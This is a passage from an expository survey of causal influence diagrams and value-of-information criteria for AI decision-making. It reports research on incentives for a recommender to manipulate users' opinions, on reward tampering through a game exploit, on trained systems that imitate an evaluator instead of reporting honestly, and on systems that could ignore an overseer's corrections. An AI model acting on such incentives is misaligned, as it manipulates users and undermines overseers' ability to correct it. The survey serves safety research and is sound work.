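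Value of control is a poor guide to what a system will do, because it includes things that the system cannot influence. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program had no way to make that happen. The algorithm's designers therefore also need to know which variables it can control through its posts.

For this they can look for an instrumental control incentive. Write *D* for the decision and *d* for an alternative choice. The incentive is present on *X* if, for some observation and some *d*, every optimal policy π satisfies

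$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{X_d}\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(D)}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(D)}].$$

Here *U* is the total utility. The left side is its expected value if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*, while *D*'s other effects stayed as they were. The graphical criterion can be applied without first finding the minimal reduction, because reduction removes only arrows into the decision, and a directed path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

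The influenced opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, but the original opinions do not. Suppose neutral posts leave opinions unchanged and users click on 5% of them. Provocative posts agitate users, who click on 6% of them but would click on only 4% without that effect. The policy that maximises clicks is to show provocative posts, and 2 of the 6 percentage points come from changing users' opinions.

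Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model would predict the clicks from the user's original opinions. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the instrumental control incentive on them disappears. The algorithm still has reason to choose posts the user would like. With the numbers above, neutral posts now score 5% and provocative ones 4%.

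This works only if the predictions concern the original user. Training the prediction model on users already agitated by earlier posts would bring the problem back. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if shown on its own. More generally, Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Posts may also change opinions as a side effect, even when the algorithm gains nothing from the change.

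### What the graph leaves open

All of these criteria require knowing the graph. Developers often know much of it, since they choose the system's inputs and objective, and they can repeat the analysis for several plausible graphs. But they may miss a path. In Super Mario World, for instance, a suitable sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which a system could in principle use to change its own reward. A graph without that path would not show the incentive to change the reward this way.

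Language models can draw such graphs themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had AI agents draw a CID of their task, consult it before acting and revise it as they went. In 4,050 tests involving harmful code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method and 31% of the time with an ordinary safety prompt. The software checked the diagrams for structural faults such as cycles, but not whether their arrows were correct.

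Even if the graph is right, an incentive it permits may be absent. The 2019 paper acknowledges this, but suggests that almost all choices of probabilities might produce an incentive if the graph permits it. The pig breeder example shows that this is false for value of information. If the policies for the second and third months are fixed, only the first decision remains. The first test is then requisite, but its result has no value, because an injection that month costs more than it gains even for a pig known to be ill. The result would still have no value if the numbers were slightly different.

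The predictions also assume optimal behaviour. The 2019 paper calls this assumption almost always unrealistic, but defends it on the grounds that systems approach optimal behaviour as they become more intelligent.

### Training objectives and what a system learns

A system may behave optimally and still pursue something other than its training objective. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use CIDs to show how this can happen. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

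In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer cannot observe correctness directly, so the feedback depends on the engineer's best guess. If this guess is right for all the code used in training, a policy of giving the correct label earns the same reward as a policy of giving the label the engineer would give. The two policies differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

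Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition. They prove that perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty if the evaluator would make mistakes under other conditions. In that case, a training method that does not favour one fully capable system over another may produce a system that imitates the evaluator.

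The result is stronger if the evaluator already makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them. In that case, every system that earns the most reward under all conditions imitates the evaluator. The proof covers almost all single-decision problems in which the system's answer affects only its reward and the best answer depends on the circumstances.

A CID with the training objective as its utility node therefore shows what training rewards. Predicting what the system will do elsewhere may require a different utility node, and it may not be possible to tell which one from the system's behaviour during training. For perfect feedback, the theorem shows that imitation is possible but not how likely it is. It also does not rule out training methods that favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues suggest, for example, feedback based on interpretability methods, which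 examine a system's internal workings.

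## AI systems that make several decisions or forget earlier ones

The 2021 criteria cover a single decision, but many AI systems, including most that learn by trial and error, make a long series of decisions. In such a series, an observation that looks useful for one decision may be worthless, because a later decision can make up for its absence.

A team has two members, a scout and a reporter, who could also be one AI system at two moments. Someone flips a fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The scout looks at the coin and passes a number, 0 or 1, to the reporter. The reporter sees both the coin and the scout's number and gives an answer. The team earns 1 if the answer matches the coin. It can always earn 1, even if the scout never looks.

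The minimal reduction gives the right answer here. As in the example of the assistant and the vet, it first removes the arrow from the scout to the reporter and then the arrow from the coin to the scout. But for diagrams with several decisions, it remained unclear whether every arrow left after the reduction could be valuable.

### A complete criterion for soluble diagrams

Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt settled this for soluble diagrams in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. Their definition of solubility, which they credit to Nilsson and Lauritzen's paper of 2000, gives each decision *D<sup>i</sup>* an extra parent Π<sup>*i*</sup>, a chance node that stands for the policy at that decision. A diagram is soluble if its decisions have an ordering *D*<sup>1</sup>, …, *D<sup>n</sup>* such that, for every *i*,

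$$\{\Pi^1,\dots,\Pi^{i-1}\}\;\perp\;(\Upsilon\cap\mathrm{de}(D^i))\;\mid\;\mathrm{fa}(D^i).$$

This means that once we know what the decision maker observes and chooses at *D<sup>i</sup>*, also knowing the policies behind the earlier decisions doesn't help us predict the utility that *D<sup>i</sup>* can affect. The team's diagram passes this test because the reporter sees both the coin and the number, so it doesn't matter how the scout picked the number.

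The theorem applies to an arrow from a chance variable *X* to a decision *D* in a soluble diagram. *X* has positive value of information for *D* under at least one choice of probabilities and utilities if and only if the arrow remains in the minimal reduction. To test a variable that *D* does not yet observe, one adds the arrow as before, and the diagram must still be soluble with that arrow included.

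To prove this, van Merwijk and colleagues needed an example for every surviving arrow in which that arrow has positive value, and the recipe for single decisions does not always produce one. Suppose the team's diagram also contains two hidden bits, labelled bit 0 and bit 1, each equally likely to have the value 0 or 1. The scout's number determines which bit the reporter sees, and the utility can depend on both bits. The scout's number is now requisite for the reporter, who needs it to know which bit is on view. The arrow from the coin to the scout therefore survives. But under the single-decision recipe, the team would still earn utility only for matching the coin, which the reporter can do alone.

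The repaired game adds a second task. The reporter must give the number of one hidden bit and state that bit's value. The team earns 1 if the value is right, and another 1 if the bit's number matches the coin. A scout who sees the coin tells the reporter how it landed. The reporter then names the bit with that number and reads off its value, and the team earns 2.

Now suppose the scout cannot see the coin and always picks 0. If the coin shows 0, the team still earns 2. If it shows 1, the reporter's best option is to name bit 1 and guess its value, which earns 1.5 on average. The best expected utility is therefore 1.75, so seeing the coin is worth 0.25 to the scout. The game works this way because the reporter knows only the bit that the scout chose to reveal, and has to repeat the scout's number to be sure of the full score for the value.

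Longer chains of decisions need a game like this for every observation along the way, so that each decision maker has a reason to pass on earlier information. These games could interfere if one revealed information about another. Van Merwijk and colleagues prevent this by copying variables and deleting arrows until the games no longer overlap. They prove that if information has value in the modified diagram, it also has value in the original.

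Their theorem leaves out remembered decisions, because the minimal reduction can keep them even when remembering them has no benefit. In the earlier example with the choices A and B, the best strategy yields 10 whether or not A is known when B is chosen. The arrow from A to B is requisite, since A affects the utility directly. But A is chosen without any observations, so the plan can fix A = 1 in advance, and observing A then adds no information when B is chosen.

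### Human orders and corrections

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the theorem to a supervised decision process that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. At each step a human suggests an action, called an order, and then the AI system acts. In the diagram, the system sees only the current order when it acts, and the human's way of giving orders is fixed. The minimal reduction keeps every arrow, so each order can have positive value of information. This supports Milli and colleagues' claim that the system can learn about its reward from the orders.

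The same holds if the human's actions also change the situation directly, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot helps a person while learning what that person wants. In both cases, the criterion shows only that orders can be useful. A system that already knew its reward exactly would learn nothing about it from orders.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, consider an instruction with which a human overseer tries to correct a system. The instruction can influence a decision only if the system observes it or one of its effects. If no such observation is material, some optimal strategy ignores the instruction, so a system trained only to maximise its utility could disregard its overseer without losing any utility. Other optimal strategies may still follow the instruction, but the training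 objective does not favour them.

### Forgetful systems and insoluble diagrams

AI systems don't have to forget as people do, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Imperfect-Recall Games* why developers may want them to. A driving assistant might have to judge a driver's skill without being allowed to store data about them. Copies of a system may not know what other copies have just seen. Developers may also test a system in simulation and then deploy it without any memory of how it acted there. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend causal influence models to also represent how a system's memories form.

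Forgetting can make a diagram insoluble, and van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem then no longer applies. Carey and colleagues give a simple example, which amounts to the first scout game with the coin hidden from the reporter. If the scout passes on the coin's value and the reporter repeats it, the team earns 1. If the reporter can't see the scout's number either, the team has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. Knowing the scout's earlier decision is therefore worth 0.5, because the reporter can learn about the coin from it.

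The diagram is insoluble because the reporter cannot interpret the number without knowing the scout's policy. The reporter should repeat the number if the scout sends 1 for heads and 0 for tails, but swap 0 and 1 if the scout does the reverse, so no single policy for the reporter is best in both cases.

This can trap single policy updating. Under the uniform strategy, the scout's number is independent of the coin, so every policy for the reporter gives an expected utility of 0.5. The reporter's answer is also independent of the number, so every policy for the scout gives 0.5 too. Because changing one policy alone doesn't help, the procedure can stop after one cycle at half the attainable utility. Whether it escapes depends on how it breaks ties. If it happens to choose a policy where the reporter repeats the number, updating the scout's policy next raises the expected utility to 1.

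### What remains open for insoluble diagrams

In 2020 Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a criterion for identifying useless observations that also works for insoluble diagrams. It can identify useless memories of earlier decisions too, because it uses the fact that some best strategy is always pure. Under a pure strategy, anyone who knows what a decision maker observed also knows what they chose. Since A observes nothing, the criterion shows that the arrow from A to B is useless.

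To apply the criterion, one chooses a group of decisions and the variables that they might stop observing. One then looks for an ordering of the variables that meets three conditions:

1. Given the decisions in the group and the observations they keep, the policies for those decisions carry no further information about the utility.
2. Each kept observation is independent of the policies and dropped variables that precede it, given the decisions and kept observations that precede it.
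3. Each decision comes after everything it observes and before everything it affects.

The final check is whether the kept observations are enough to reconstruct the dropped ones. Variables that pass every check are safe to drop, but nobody has shown that the criterion finds every useless observation.

Carey and colleagues filled part of this gap with a theorem about diagrams in which every decision can affect the utility, every observation is requisite and condition 1 fails for every observation. In such a diagram, each observation has positive value of information under at least one choice of probabilities and utilities, even if the observation is a remembered decision. The theorem covers the scout game with the hidden coin.

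The hard part of the proof is to stop information from reaching a decision by another route when an arrow is missing. Suppose a manager has to state a hidden bit, and a clue shows whether the bit matches a coin. An assistant sees the coin and the clue and sends the manager a one-bit message. The manager sees the message and the coin. If the assistant forwards the clue, the manager needs the coin to interpret it. But the assistant can work out the hidden bit and send that instead, so the manager no longer needs the coin.

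Carey and colleagues solve this by hiding more information than the message can hold. There are now two hidden bits, and the coin determines which one the assistant sees. The manager has to name either bit by its number and state its value. The message can hold the value but not the number as well, so the manager needs the coin to know which bit the message describes. Seeing the coin raises the manager's best expected utility from 0.75 to 1.

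Such tricks do not work for every diagram. In another of Carey and colleagues' examples, two intermediate decisions can together hide one bit of information, which a later decision maker recovers by checking whether the two choices differ. Carey and colleagues found no general way to prevent this, so it remains open whether conditions 2 and 3 and the final check are needed.

Work from 2026 does not appear to have closed the gap. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) still offers only a sufficient condition for dropping observations. It does give a complete graphical answer to the related question of which variables might be best to control when the system observes nothing. More control can lead to worse results. Suppose a switch moves a lever, the lever affects an outcome, and a hidden coin sometimes flips both the lever and the outcome. If the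 system sets only the switch, the two flips cancel and it can succeed every time. If it sets the lever directly, only the outcome flips, and it succeeds half the time.

In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study by what factor extra information could raise the best expected payoff in a decision tree whose chance probabilities are fixed but whose payoffs can be any non-negative numbers. For example, if a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, an inspection can at most double what the buyer expects to gain. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, calculating the largest possible gain from better memory is harder than an NP-complete problem. Their factor measures how large the gain could be in a given tree, whereas Lee and Bareinboim's criterion tests whether a graph allows any gain.

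### Several agents

So far all decision makers have shared one utility. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) studies diagrams in which each agent has its own decisions and utility. In a graph of the agents' policies, an arrow runs from policy P to policy Q whenever the choice of P can change which Q is best. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own policies form no cycle. When there is only one agent, van Merwijk and colleagues treat sufficient recall as another name for solubility. The scout and the reporter with the hidden coin, taken as one forgetful agent, lack sufficient recall because the best policy for each depends on the other's.

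If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent randomises independently at each decision, if it randomises at all. If there is also no cycle between the policies of different agents, the game has an equilibrium without any randomising. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, a driverless taxi knows whether it has met its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer Alice a discount. Alice doesn't know about the quota, but she cares only about the price, so the taxi's policy doesn't affect which reply is best for her.

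Forgetting can remove the guarantee. In another example, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. He loses automatically if his two answers disagree.

No equilibrium exists if Bob randomises independently each time. If Alice always played heads, Bob would answer tails twice, and Alice would want to switch to tails. The same happens if she always plays tails, so in an equilibrium she would have to randomise. She would do that only if Bob were as likely to answer heads twice as tails twice. Write *p* and *q* for his probabilities of heads on the two occasions. Then *pq* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which means that *q* = 1 − *p*. The probability that his answers disagree is

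$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p^2+(1-p)^2\ge\tfrac12.$$

He therefore forfeits at least half the time. When he doesn't forfeit, he wins and loses equally often, so his expected payoff is at most −1/2. But he could get at least 0 by giving the same answer twice, choosing whichever side Alice plays less often, so this is not an equilibrium either.

The game has an equilibrium again if Bob can toss a single coin beforehand and use the result for both answers, while Alice also plays each side half the time. Each then has an expected payoff of 0. A lone agent that forgets would gain nothing from such a coin, because some pure strategy is always at least as good. The coin helps Bob because Alice could exploit him if he used a pure strategy.

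Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter forgets which side they chose. They prove that it is computationally hard to tell whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium in independent policies, even with just two players who have opposed interests and only one of whom forgets. They also note that a coin toss shared between decisions is a form of memory, so this remedy may not be available to a system built to forget.
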